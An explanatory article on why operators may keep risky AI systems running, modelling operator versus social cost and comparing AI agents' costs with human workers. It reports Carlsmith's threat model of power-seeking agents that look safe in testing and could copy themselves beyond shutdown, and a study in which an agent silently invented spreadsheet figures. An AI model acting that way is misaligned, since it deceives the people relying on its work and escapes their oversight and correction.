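# Economic incentives to keep deployed AI systems running despite safety concerns

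## Why money can weigh against switching off a risky AI system

A deployed AI system is one that customers, the public or the developer's own staff already use. Some deployed systems turn out to cause harm, or to carry a risk that nobody noticed before release. A company that earns or saves money by running such a system is often the one deciding whether to leave it running, limit it or take it out of use. If the company stopped, it would lose that income or those savings, while much of the harm from continuing would fall on other people. Economists call this kind of harm to others an externality.

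Writers on AI safety worry that a dangerous system's commercial value will deter people from restricting it or switching it off. The worry applies both to a shop's chatbot that gives customers wrong advice and to a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) whose skills could help an attacker. The sums differ enormously, but in both cases someone has to weigh the system's commercial value against the risk of keeping it running.

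A developer pays to train a model once, before the model earns anything, and training frontier models keeps getting more expensive. Each request to the finished model then uses computing power that costs little compared with training, so further sales help the developer recover the training cost, which it cannot do by switching the model off.

### The steps available and who can take them

An operator, meaning whoever runs the system, can do four things short of carrying on as before:

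- To *restrict* a system is to leave it running with fewer functions, fewer users or more safeguards. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, did this in June 2026 when it suspended highway driving and recalled the software on all its vehicles, according to Noema's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*.
- To *withdraw* a system or a version of it is to take it out of use, for a time or for good, while the developer keeps the files and can bring it back.
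- To *shut down* a system is to stop every running copy, including the copies that the developer uses itself.
- To *pause* is to stop training or releasing further models for a time. Existing products may keep selling throughout, so a pause puts future income at risk and can leave present income untouched.

A developer can take all of these steps as long as every copy of the system is on computers the developer controls, but that may not always be the case. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith points out that a laboratory can easily shut down a system it notices trying to open a Bitcoin wallet, but might find it very hard to eradicate one that has already copied itself onto an unknown number of computers.

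A business customer, such as a bank that rents a model for its help desk, can restrict or drop only its own chatbot, and the model keeps running for everybody else. A government can order a developer or a customer to act where the law gives it the power. A shutdown could cost the developer sales and the bank whatever it saved on staff. A government would lose neither directly, though it may see the domestic AI industry as a national asset.

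### A rule for deciding

In the simplest treatment, the operator compares a fairly certain income with an uncertain loss. Let *B* stand for the profit from running the system for one more day, *p* for the chance that this day's running causes a disaster, and *L* for the whole loss that the disaster would inflict on everyone. The operator would bear only a share *s* of that loss itself, through damages, fines, repairs and customers who leave. It gains by continuing when

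*B* > *p* × *s* × *L*

Society as a whole gains only when

*W* > *p* × *L*

where *W* is the operator's profit plus whatever customers and others get from the system beyond what they pay for it.

An invented example shows how much the two conditions can differ. Suppose a system earns $10 million in profit a day and has a 0.1% chance each day of causing a $50 billion loss, of which the operator would bear 5%. Assume for now that the profit is the only benefit.

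| Invented figures | The operator alone | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of one more day | $10 million | $10 million |
| Loss if the disaster happens | $2.5 billion | $50 billion |
| Expected loss per day at 0.1% | $2.5 million | $50 million |
| Net result of continuing | gain of $7.5 million | loss of $40 million |
| Daily risk above which stopping pays | 0.4% | 0.02% |

At any daily risk of disaster between 0.02% and 0.4%, the operator gains by keeping the system running, even though it should stop in the public interest. To align the two interests at a daily risk of 0.1%, a court, a regulator or angry customers would have to make the operator bear more than 20% of the loss. That daily risk adds up to about a 31% chance of disaster over a year. Even if disaster struck on the last day of every year, the operator would come out ahead, because its yearly profit of $3.65 billion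 exceeds the $2.5 billion it stands to lose in a disaster.

One reason *s* can be small is that a company cannot pay more than it has. If the operator in the example is worth $2.5 billion, it loses $2.5 billion in a $50 billion disaster and the same amount in a disaster ten times worse. Any harm beyond what it can pay does not affect its calculation. A proposal in Oxford Law Blogs (2025), called shared residual liability, addresses this gap. If a frontier AI firm caused a catastrophe it could not pay for, all the other frontier firms would have to cover the excess, each in proportion to how risky it is.

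The example leaves out what customers gain, which tilts it towards stopping. If users got $45 million a day out of the system beyond what they paid, *W* would be $55 million, and continuing would be right for society as well as for the operator. Customers who have built their work around a model also lose money, time and function when they have to replace it with another system or with people. Economists call these losses switching costs. They need not be technical. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in a conversation that O'Reilly published, described changes in a model's personality as "a whole new switching cost". An operator that keeps a risky system running has therefore not necessarily put money before safety. Judging whether it has requires looking at who gains from keeping the system running, and how much.

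The same arithmetic explains why an operator may readily restrict a system that it would never withdraw. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million a day in lost sales and halves the risk. The operator installs it because its own expected loss falls by $1.25 million a day. A stricter safeguard costs $4 million a day and removes nine-tenths of the risk. The operator rejects it because its own expected loss would fall by only $2.25 million a day, even though the total expected loss would fall by $45 million. Self-interest can therefore lead an operator to adopt real safety measures but still leave much of the risk in place.

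### Why people might run a system they believe dangerous

The rule describes a self-interested operator. In *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks*, written for the research organisation AI Impacts, Katja Grace (2022) argues that knowing a system could cause human extinction would not reliably remove the incentive to deploy it, even though extinction would also kill the operator's own staff.

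Her argument begins with externalities. A person may intensely dislike the prospect of extinction and still use an AI system that makes it more likely. This can happen if the system helps them materially, the harm is only a risk or is far enough in the future that they enjoy the benefits first, and they do not value humanity's survival radically more than everything else in life. Since most of the harm of extinction falls on others, such a person will run more risk than is good for society.

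In one of Grace's two examples, somebody needs a lawyer and can pay $100 for an AI system or $10,000 for a human. The client believes that the AI lawyer has bad motives and that paying such systems is slowly taking power away from humanity. But one case adds very little to that process, so the client is unwilling to pay thousands of dollars more for a human.

In the other example, a developer must choose between deploying the largest model so far and trying to call the project off. The developer believes that models become a threat to humanity at some unknown size, and sees a 1% chance that this model is dangerous. Calling off the project would badly damage the developer's career. If the developer values the future of humanity at less than ten times that career, a 1% chance of losing the future counts for less than a tenth of the career, so the developer chooses to deploy.

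The two cases differ in how much harm a single decision can do. The client is right that one purchase hardly matters, since the harm comes from millions of purchases made separately. The developer's 1% risk, in a world of eight billion people, amounts to an expected 80 million deaths. The developer can treat this as a private trade-off only because nobody else has a say. An outside body with the power to stop the launch would find that choice easy, but it would have almost nothing to act on in the lawyer's case.

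Grace adds a coordination problem. If a person expects others to deploy the dangerous system anyway, holding back prevents little harm and gives up just as much. In the decision rule, *p* shrinks from the chance of disaster to the amount by which that person's choice changes it. When many people reason this way, each has grounds to deploy, including those who would have refused if the decision had been theirs alone. She expects such situations to be common, partly because in many scenarios the harm comes decades after the choice that led to it, and partly because people often care much less about benefits to future strangers than about immediate benefits to themselves.

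In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) challenges the coordination part of her own earlier argument, asking what makes it so hard to agree not to build more dangerous AI. She grants that an average person would face obstacles, but points to four people who seem to be giving in to the race while telling the public that AI poses a huge and imminent risk to humanity. The coordination argument gets weaker as the number of decision-makers falls, because the heads of a few companies can negotiate with one another in a way that a million clients of AI lawyers cannot.

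Carlsmith starts instead with the reasons to expect caution. He observes that if engineers could not build planes that stay in the air, people would not fly, so we would not see constant crashes. Similarly, if developers cannot give house-cleaning robots the right objectives, the likely result is an unprofitable robot business rather than many dead cats. Failure is also expensive. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft cost an estimated $20 billion directly, with tens of billions more in cancelled orders.

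He worries about AI agents that pass this test, plan, understand their own situation and would seek power in unintended ways under certain circumstances, but behave well and are very useful until then. He separates what decision-makers believe about such a system from what they stand to gain or lose. Their beliefs depend on how hard they have looked for problems, how good their tests are and whether the system has deceived them. The gains he lists include profit, power, prestige, solving social problems, the thrill of discovery and keeping up with a competitor or getting there first. Some of these gains come even if the system later misbehaves, since a company can profit from it in the meantime. Decision-makers may also expect the misbehaviour to be rare, small or easy to contain.

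Carlsmith illustrates the incentive to use a risky AI system with an imaginary species of chimpanzee that scientists have engineered to be far more intelligent than humans. The chimps, kept in a laboratory, will design vaccines, energy technology or winning business strategies in return for food and entertainment, but would seize power if they could. He thinks leaving them unused would become steadily harder, especially during a pandemic, and that those who abstained would lose to rivals who did not. Having many actors makes this worse, because even if most are careful, whoever is most optimistic about the risk or cares least about it will still deploy the system.

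He is more cautious than Grace about comparing extinction risk with ordinary externalities. Someone who emits carbon suffers little from it personally, whereas a large enough AI failure could quickly kill the people who caused it. He argues, however, that a single decision to deploy may add only slightly to that danger, and that people have often risked their lives for glory, victory or scientific discovery.

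He considers it plausible but not certain that such systems will be deployed. His conclusion depends on two further judgements that he also calls plausible: that it will be much easier to build agents that look safe in testing than agents that are safe, and that developers will struggle to predict everything a system meets once in use. He acknowledges that serious incidents could lead to recalls, new laws, international agreements and even bans, and cites the retreat from nuclear power after well-known accidents. He contrasts this with climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to form a consensus in the 1980s, but the problem continues to grow.

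### Where markets underpay for safety

Grace and Carlsmith write about extreme risks, but the same underlying problem arises with ordinary ones. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, lists several market failures, in which companies that follow their own interest produce a bad result for society. The basic one is harm to third parties. When somebody uses an AI system to make sexual images of a person without consent, the victim suffers psychological and social harm that does not appear in the developer's accounts, so the developer has too little reason to spend money on preventing it.

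Competition adds to this pressure, because a company that delays a release for further testing may lose customers to one that does not. Governments face similar pressure when they consider AI economically and strategically important to their country. Bengio and colleagues note that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that there is little evidence on whether these work over the long term.

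Liability law could raise the operator's share of the loss, but victims often cannot trace a harm to a particular design choice. Responsibility is also spread over the model's developer, the company that built an application on it, the business that deployed the application, and the person who typed the request. The more AI agents act without human oversight, the harder it is to assign fault. Repairing a system already in use is also awkward because a change to one widely used model can disrupt many services at once.

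The industry's cost structure may push the same way. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites economic theory and studies of other industries which indicate that firms in highly competitive markets tend to spend too little on safety when fixed costs are high, the cost of serving one more customer is low, and the product becomes more valuable as more people use it. A long delay between action and harm has a similar effect, since a company pays for safety now and can only guess at what it will save later. This evidence is indirect, as the report found no direct studies of safety investment in the AI market.

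Pressure can also come from inside the company. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insurance for frontier AI, argues that managers probably put short-term revenue growth ahead of long-term safety, and that even start-ups with very high valuations feel pressure to survive as well as to win the market. A year without sales may end such a firm, so an estimate of *B* based on daily profit is too low. The paper favours compulsory insurance against catastrophic risks. Insurers would require minimum safety measures as a condition of cover, and the operator would pay for part of the risk in advance through its premium.

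### The reply from reputation and liability

Narayanan and his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor expect market forces to do more to keep AI under control. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they predict that companies will keep humans in control of AI largely for commercial reasons: "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." A robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would be shut down and redesigned immediately. More generally, organisations give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work.

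Narayanan and Kapoor take their main evidence from self-driving cars. They compare four companies and find that safety correlated with commercial success. Waymo had the most careful approach and the best safety record, and it leads the market. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber, which had a notoriously lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit. Tesla faced lawsuits and regulators, but the cost was still unclear when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote. They believe the safety records partly caused the commercial results.

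Four companies make a small sample, and the example supports a narrower claim than the one about business sense. By Narayanan and Kapoor's own account, Cruise's position suffered more from the government taking away its licence than from passengers choosing other companies. Their argument relies on regulation as well as customers. They call races to the bottom on safety extremely common in history, with examples including garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mines and early aviation, and they credit regulation with ending such races by making companies pay for the harm they caused. In terms of the decision rule, they expect *s* to be high or expect governments to raise it. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* allows for a similar effect without regulation, because a company that releases risky models could lose its users' trust, and over the long run that might outweigh the pressure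 to move fast.

The reply is strongest where harm is frequent, visible and easy to trace, as with car crashes. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves offer social media as a counterexample. Researchers still dispute what recommendation algorithms do to people, individual harms are hard to attribute to a particular product, and market forces arguably failed to align revenue with the public good. They also concede that a very large operator might do catastrophic damage before its bad record put it out of business.

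Better attribution would still leave another gap. A system with a 0.1% daily chance of disaster works properly on 999 days out of 1,000. Customers see a good product, so its reputation grows, and so does the income the operator would lose by switching it off. Operators fix errors that annoy users, but a rare and severe failure, the kind that concerns Carlsmith, gives no such warning in advance.

In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue against government restrictions on what AI companies may release. Rivals, especially states, can match the most capable models within months, so keeping one model off the market gains little time. Restrictions also burden a tool's makers and honest users because a few people would misuse it. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather society invested in resilience through better defences for hospitals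 and power grids, screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and rewards for people who report security flaws.

Such measures lower *L* and leave the system running. In the invented example, the damage from the disaster would have to fall from $50 billion to $10 billion before keeping the system running made sense for society, which gives an idea of how much resilience is needed. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government has so far done little of this. A decision about a risky system has to be based on the defences in place at the time.

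### When competition raises spending on safety

Competition may make AI companies careless or careful, depending partly on how the market works. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Nikita Tsoy (2026) uses a formal model to separate these effects. Tsoy considers one provider of a large language model and at least two competing firms that use it. In his example, the firms are travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. A chatbot may give a customer wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking, which damages the agency's reputation.

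Events in the model run in a fixed order. The provider decides how much to spend on safety training. Each firm then bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model. Next, each firm decides how much safety training to add with its own data, and finally the firms compete by choosing how much to sell. A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

*a* + *b* / *E*^*β*

where *E* is the effective amount of safety training data behind its chatbot, *a* is the unit cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* measures how much imperfect training costs the firm through accidents, and *β* measures how fast extra data reduces those accidents. Data from the provider helps every firm, but fits each firm's task less well than the firm's own data. In the main version only the firms pay for accidents; Tsoy reports similar results when the provider is liable too.

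Each firm adds data until *E* reaches

(*β* × *b* × *A* / *λ*)^(1/(1+*β*))

where *λ* is the price of one more data point and *A* measures how strongly the firm's profit reacts to its unit cost. If the provider has already supplied that much, the firm adds nothing.

Competition affects safety spending through *A*. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, sells more and takes business from its rivals. Because each firm counts the business it wins but not what its rivals lose, competing firms generally spend more on safety than they would if they jointly maximised the industry's profit. With five firms that sell very similar services (0.8 on the model's similarity scale from 0 to 1), *A* is about 3.7 times as large as under such a joint decision. If *β* equals 1, each firm then aims for nearly twice as much safety data.

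Competition can also lower spending on safety by reducing the sales and profits that justify it. Each firm aims for less safety as more firms enter the market. Firms also aim for less as their products become more alike, as long as the products are still quite different. Once the products are close substitutes, competition for customers becomes the stronger effect, and greater similarity leads firms to aim for more safety. The provider, by contrast, gains more from its training as the number of firms grows, because the training serves all of them at once. In a large enough market, it may do all the safety work itself.

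The provider may still spend less on safety than would be best for the industry. Each firm bargains with it separately, and the provider captures only part of what its safety work is worth to them. The firms would together be willing to pay for more, but they can't do so through separate bargaining. In the model, a legal minimum for safety never lowers spending and raises it when set high enough, though a very strict minimum can lead firms to give up the technology or drive the provider out of the market. Larger fines raise *b*, which increases spending.

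These results qualify the claim that competition always reduces safety, but they concern accidents that are frequent enough for a firm to measure and that cost the firm something. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, and his main measure of welfare does not directly count harm to consumers. He also assumes that access to the model never lets one firm drive out the others. The results depend on *b*, the accident cost that the firm itself bears, which has the same role as the operator's share *s* in the decision rule. Where victims are strangers to the firm and nobody can trace the harm, *b* is close to zero, so even strong competition produces little safety. Tsoy's model also deals with how much to spend on a system that stays in use and does not include the option of switching it off.

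### Four questions for each case

Theory leaves the outcome open, since it depends on quantities that vary from one system to the next. Four questions bring them out in an actual case:

1. What did the operator know about the harm, and when? Without a date one cannot tell an operator that carried on in ignorance from one that carried on despite a warning.
2. What was running the system worth, and to whom? Profit for the developer, savings for a business customer and benefits for users all count in favour of continuing, but only the first two may reach the people who decide.
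3. What did the operator stop, and what kept running? A company can announce a pause while its products go on selling, or remove one function and keep the rest.
4. Who or what forced the decision? It may have been a regulator, a court, customers, staff, investors or the operator's own rules, and the answer shows what made the harm expensive enough to act on.

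## What an AI system and a low-paid worker cost for the same task

For a business that uses AI in place of staff, the main value of keeping a system running is the wages it saves. Comparing a worker's pay with the price of computing can overstate that saving, because it leaves out the work of getting a reply the business can send. A model can draft a reply to a customer for a fraction of a cent, less than any worker would be paid, but somebody may have to read the draft, reject it and ask for another, or apologise later for a mistake that nobody caught.

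### Cost per accepted task

A fairer measure is the full cost of one usable piece of work. Let *C* be the running cost of one attempt, *V* the cost of checking it, and *q* the success rate, meaning the share of attempts that pass the check. One accepted piece of work takes 1/*q* attempts on average. Some accepted work still contains an error that the checker missed. If *m* is the chance of such an error and *D* is the damage it does, then

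cost per accepted task = (*C* + *V*) / *q* + *m* × *D*

The same sum works for a person, except that the running cost is the hourly wage *w* multiplied by the hours *t* that the task takes:

cost per accepted task = (*w* × *t* + *V*) / *q* + *m* × *D*

The values of *V*, *q* and *m* will usually differ between the AI system and the worker. The wage should include everything an hour of work costs the employer, such as payroll taxes, supervision, equipment and paid time between tasks.

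Leaving missed errors aside, comparing (*C* + *V*) / *q* with *H* correctly shows whether to try the AI first, whether the operator retries each failed task until an attempt succeeds or hands it to a person. Retrying is often pointless, because a system that cannot read a scanned bill will probably fail on the second try as well. If the operator instead hands every failure to a person, who charges *H*, trying the AI first costs *C* + *V* + (1 − *q*) × *H* per task. That is less than *H* exactly when (*C* + *V*) / *q* is less than *H*.

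*Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that do office and professional work, cites research in which agents of similar accuracy needed different amounts of human review to reach the same standard. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over several steps, using tools such as a browser or a spreadsheet.) The survey also cites evidence that the software around a model can change the running cost substantially with little effect on the success rate. A business must also pay to repair failures, connect the agent to its other systems and maintain it over the years.

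Banerjee and Singh (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, build a similar comparison into a mathematical model of a whole organisation. In their model, an AI system replaces an employee when it costs less after accounting for unreliability, legal compliance and damage to reputation. They assume that human pay rises with skill at least as fast as the cost of AI does. If this holds, the saving tends to be largest where AI replaces highly paid employees and smallest at the bottom of the pay scale.

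### Agents against qualified freelancers

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of prices. The researchers gave people and AI agents the same 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, administration, writing and design, including matching invoices, checking attendance records and designing a company's web page. For each task they hired three freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork, 48 in all. The freelancers had relevant education and current professional experience, and were not low-paid workers doing routine jobs. The researchers also looked at their portfolios and client ratings, and let them use any software, including AI.

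The people charged $24.79 per task on average. OpenHands, an open-source agent, cost $0.94 per task when it ran on GPT-4o and $2.39 when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4, making it 96.2% and 90.4% cheaper. On tasks that both people and agents completed, the agents in the study took 88.3% less time.

However, the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than people's. Some of the failures were hard to spot. In one task, an agent could not extract the figures from photographed bills, so it made up plausible numbers and put them in a spreadsheet without mentioning it. In another, an agent had trouble reading the company reports it had been given and searched the internet for reports. People sometimes did more than the instructions required. Two of the three who designed the web page made it work on phones and tablets as well as laptops, which none of the agents did.

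A spreadsheet of made-up figures looks finished, so the checker has to open the bills and compare them line by line. This can take much of the time the task itself would have taken. Among the hired freelancers, those who handed a whole task to an AI tool worked 17.7% more slowly than those who used none, partly because they had to verify and correct the output. Those who used AI for single steps worked 24.3% faster. The slowdown figure comes from only a few people, because only about a quarter of the freelancers used AI and only a quarter of those handed over whole tasks. The freelancers who handed over whole tasks may also have been less expert to begin with.

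### A worked example

Take the dearer of the two agents, at $2.39 an attempt. Assume that a checker paid $20 an hour spends ten minutes on each attempt, which adds $3.33, and that half the attempts pass. The cost per accepted task is

($2.39 + $3.33) / 0.5 = $11.44

The total so far, $11.44, is almost five times the running cost but less than half the $24.79 that a person charges. If 5% of the accepted tasks contain an error that the checker missed, and each error costs $300 to fix, the total rises by $15 to $26.44, which is more than the person charges.

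The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The comparison so far favours the person because it includes no errors or checking costs for the person's work. If the client spent the same $3.33 on checking the freelancer's work, the human price would rise to $28.12 and the agent would be cheaper again. People also make errors that checkers miss. Without the extra $3.33 for checking, the agent loses its advantage only when its rate of missed errors exceeds the person's by about 4.5 percentage points ($13.35 / $300 = 0.0445).

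The comparison also depends on who pays for the errors. Suppose the client bears only a fifth of the $300 and its customers bear the rest. Using the agent then costs the client $14.44, well below the price of a person, but the total cost to everyone is still $26.44. The client's one-fifth share is the operator's share of the loss, *s* in the decision rule, applied to a single spreadsheet.

### Success and damage in office tasks

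Agents are now much better than the models in that comparison. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) measured the improvement by running 24 models released between 2023 and 2026 on the same 690 office tasks. The tasks take place in a simulated company with a calendar, an inbox, website statistics, customer records and a project board. For example, an agent might have to book a meeting if a colleague has overdue work. A program checks whether the databases end up in the correct state, so an agent can complete the task in any way that produces that state. An email to the wrong person counts as a harmful side effect.

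The table lists the best model, the cheapest, and four others. The last column shows the cost per task divided by the success rate, excluding the costs of checking and damage.

| Model | Tasks completed | Tasks with harmful side effects | Cost per task | Running cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 97.7% | 1.9% | $0.355 | $0.363 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.2% | 2.5% | $0.182 | $0.189 |
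| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92.0% | 3.0% | $0.067 | $0.073 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 88.0% | 6.8% | $0.022 | $0.025 |
| Qwen3.5 | 70.7% | 21.4% | $0.003 | $0.004 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 61.3% | 22.3% | $0.307 | $0.501 |

Fable 5 costs more than a hundred times as much per task as Qwen3.5, which anyone can download and run, but Qwen3.5 does harm on more than one task in five. The two models cost the same per attempt if each harmful action costs the business just over $1.80 on average, and Fable 5 is cheaper if the average is higher. Counting the tasks that Qwen3.5 leaves undone lowers this threshold. A single message sent to the wrong customer could easily cost more than $1.80 in staff time alone.

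The model that completes the most tasks also does the least damage, and Styles and Miller conclude that capability and safety go together on this test. Fable 5 fails 2.3% of the tasks, and most of those failures are harmful, which does not fit their claim that the strongest agents now fail almost entirely in harmless ways. These harmful failures are rare, but a business that has stopped checking because the agent is nearly always right will not catch them.

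Real offices are harder to work in than the test office. Styles and Miller note that a real inbox holds thousands of old messages. They also note that the tasks and answers have been public since 2024, so newer models may have seen them in training. Their cost figures are upper estimates based on list prices, without the discounts that providers give for text sent repeatedly. They advise using the figures to rank models by cost rather than to predict actual spending.

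### Paid remote projects

*Remote Labor Index* (2025) introduced a much harder test, made up of 240 freelance projects that clients had paid for. The projects come from 23 fields, including architecture, product design, animation, audio and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the AI agent's work with what a paid professional delivered and judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. Scale Labs, one of the two organisations behind the test, reports on its results page, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, that the average project cost $632.60 and took a person 28.9 hours, which works out at about $22 an hour.

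The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects when the test appeared in October 2025. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported that the top score had risen to 16.1% by July 2026, with Claude Fable 5 in the lead. Scale Labs now lists that model at 15.8% and Claude Opus 4.8, in second place, at 8.3%.

At a rate of 15.8%, trying the agent first saves a client money only if running it and checking its work together cost less than about $100 on a project of average price. Half of the projects cost $200 or less, and for a $200 project the limit is about $32. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the testers allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 a project and the other new models up to $50. Actual spending may have been well below these caps, but a client who spent the full $150 on each project of average price would lose money even if checking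 were free.

Scale Labs also reports a measure of cost savings that counts a failed project as a saving of zero. A client's saving would be negative, because the client would have paid for the attempt and for someone to check it.

Checking this kind of work takes skill. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation that developed the test with Scale Labs, built an automated judge and adjusted it until it agreed overall with human evaluators on older models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted only 6.25%, so at least 65% of the projects it passed should have been rejected. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was malformed. To notice this, the judge would have had to open the 3D model in the right software and inspect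 it, and current agents still operate professional software badly.

Success rates differ widely between kinds of work. Early successes were concentrated in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval. The Center for AI Safety also found that the success rate does not fall as projects take people longer, so an agent may finish in minutes digital art that would take a person hours, but fail at a short musical transcription. A client who knows which projects suit the agent can give it only those and get a much better success rate than the 15.8% average. A person may charge hundreds of dollars for one of these projects, in which case the agent is much cheaper even with the cost of careful checking included.

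In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the Remote Labor Index and two similar tests. They expect better scores to go along with real usefulness, but point out that the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained. A high score would therefore not mean that an agent could do a whole job.

Work inside companies comes with vaguer instructions. For *AlphaEval*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 94 tasks from seven companies that use agents in their main business. The best combination of model and software scored 64.41 out of 100, but the same model scored 53.45 in a different company's software. Average scores ranged from 62.0 in technology research to 30.0 in human resources, so a success rate from one field could be very inaccurate for a business in another.

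Many companies don't know the success rate of their own AI systems. Lu and colleagues surveyed 27 companies that make AI products, and 63% had little confidence that a new model improved their product. About a quarter had no explicit criteria for judging this. Such a company can see the running cost on a bill but has to guess the success rate and the chance of a missed error.

### When the worker is low-paid

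None of these comparisons involves low-paid workers. The Remote Labor Index excludes customer service because its projects involve no direct contact with clients. If we ignore checking and errors on both sides, the AI system and the worker cost the same under the formula when the hourly wage equals the AI's cost per completed task divided by the hours a person needs to do it.

If a person takes two minutes to do one of the simulated office tasks, Fable 5, at $0.363 per completed task, is cheaper than anyone who costs more than about $10.90 an hour. The threshold is about $2.20 an hour for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 13 cents for Qwen3.5. A worker who costs $5 an hour would therefore be cheaper than the most reliable model but more expensive than a somewhat less reliable one. When pay is low, an employer who insists on automating has more reason to choose cheaper models, which also do more harm on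 this test.

Firms have long moved call-centre work to countries with lower wages. Gartner (2026), a technology consultancy, predicts that by 2030 generative AI will cost more than $3 for each customer enquiry it resolves, which it says is more than many offshore workers cost for the same service. Gartner expects this because data centres are becoming more expensive, AI vendors are moving from subsidised growth to profit, and companies are using AI for more complicated enquiries, which require more computing and expensive specialists.

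An AI system that costs $3 per enquiry can be cheaper or more expensive than a worker, depending on the worker's hourly cost and how long each enquiry takes. If an enquiry takes ten minutes, the AI system is cheaper only if the worker costs more than $18 an hour. If it takes half an hour, the threshold falls to $6. An offshore worker might earn $4 an hour and cost the employer another $4 in supervision, premises and idle time. At four enquiries an hour, this worker costs $2 per enquiry, so the firm would save $1 per enquiry with an AI system that costs $1 and lose $1 with one that costs $3.

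The forecast covers the whole service, not just the model. In *Will AI Cost More Than Offshore Human Agents in Customer Service?*, Clark lists some of the other expenses, such as the software that coordinates the system's steps, the controls on what it may do, and the tools that search a company's own documents. A firm pays for much of this whether it handles a thousand enquiries or a million, so a large call centre can have a far lower cost per enquiry than a small one using the same model.

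Patrick Quinlan, a Gartner analyst, told Customer Experience Dive, a trade publication, that full automation "will be prohibitively expensive for most organizations". Gartner's claim is a forecast for 2030, which is weaker evidence than a measurement, and it covers many offshore workers, not all. Still, it gives reason to doubt that an AI system is always cheaper once it can do the job.

### Why price trends disagree

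Gartner expects the cost of AI to rise, while many people in the industry say it is collapsing. Both can be right because they measure different things.

Providers charge by the token, a fragment of text that is often shorter than a word. The bill for a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens, and agents use many. In the office test, the instructions and the list of tools came to about 7,000 tokens, and the software sent them again every time the agent took a step. An agent that takes ten steps therefore processes about 70,000 tokens of this text, in addition to any text specific to the task. If the price per token halves but the next agent takes three times as many steps, the task becomes 50% more expensive.

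A second way to track prices is to find the cheapest model that reaches a fixed quality of work. By this measure, AI has become much cheaper. Styles and Miller found that Qwen3.5 did better than GPT-4, the best model of early 2024, at about a hundredth of the cost. Most of the fall in price comes from open-weight models, which many competing companies can host.

Someone who always buys the best model pays about the same per task as before. GPT-4 Turbo, from 2023, cost $0.307 per office task and completed 61.3% of the tasks, while Fable 5 costs $0.355 and completes 97.7%. The cost can even rise from one version to the next. OpenAI's GPT-5 cost $0.050 per task and completed 84.3%. Its successor, GPT-5.5, cost about four times as much, completed 94.9%, and cut harmful side effects from 13.0% to 3.9%.

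On the freelance projects, the testers raised the spending limit from $30 per project at the launch to $150 for Fable 5, partly because its tokens cost more. The maximum running cost per accepted project still fell from $1,200 to about $950, because the success rate rose faster than the limit.

The cost of automating customer service depends largely on which enquiries a firm automates. A firm that keeps to the same simple questions can switch to ever cheaper models, so Gartner's $3 looks high. Disputes and complaints will need stronger models and more steps, and mistakes in handling them will do more damage. Vendors may also be selling below cost to win customers. If so, today's price is a poor guide to what a firm will pay once it has dismissed the staff who could do the work instead.

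### The price of going back to people

A business that discovers its AI system causes harm can estimate what it would lose by switching the system off and using people again. For a firm with *N* tasks a year, the annual loss is *N* times the difference between the human cost and the AI cost per accepted task. This loss is *B*, the profit from continuing, in the decision rule.

A firm can easily overestimate what it would lose by going back to people. If a business gives 100,000 tasks a year to the agent from the worked example, a manager who looks only at the running cost sees a difference of $22.40 per task and concludes that going back would cost $2.24 million a year. Including checking and failed attempts reduces the loss to $1.34 million. If missed errors are also included, going back would save $165,000, as long as the people made none of their own. The running cost appears on a monthly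 bill, while the other costs are spread across salaries, refunds and lost customers, and overlooking them favours leaving the system on.

The pay of the people who would take over matters just as much. Two firms might run the same faulty chatbot, each handling a million enquiries a year at $1 apiece. If the first switched it off, it would send the work to offshore staff at $2 per enquiry and pay an extra $1 million a year. The second would have to use local staff at $6 and pay an extra $5 million. The risk to customers is the same, but the second firm has five times as much financial reason to tolerate it. Where AI replaces very cheap labour, the financial obstacle to switching it off may be small. If the chatbot cost Gartner's $3 per enquiry, the first firm would save money by switching it off.

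These sums hold only if workers are available. Firms that replaced their staff with chatbots may have to recruit and train new workers first, while enquiries go unanswered. A firm can protect itself by keeping some of the work with people. If the second firm kept a tenth of its enquiries with local staff, it would pay an extra $500,000 a year and would have trained workers and working procedures ready when it needed them. It might also need them for legal reasons, since Gartner expects new rules on AI to raise the volume of customer service that involves a human agent by 30% by 2028.

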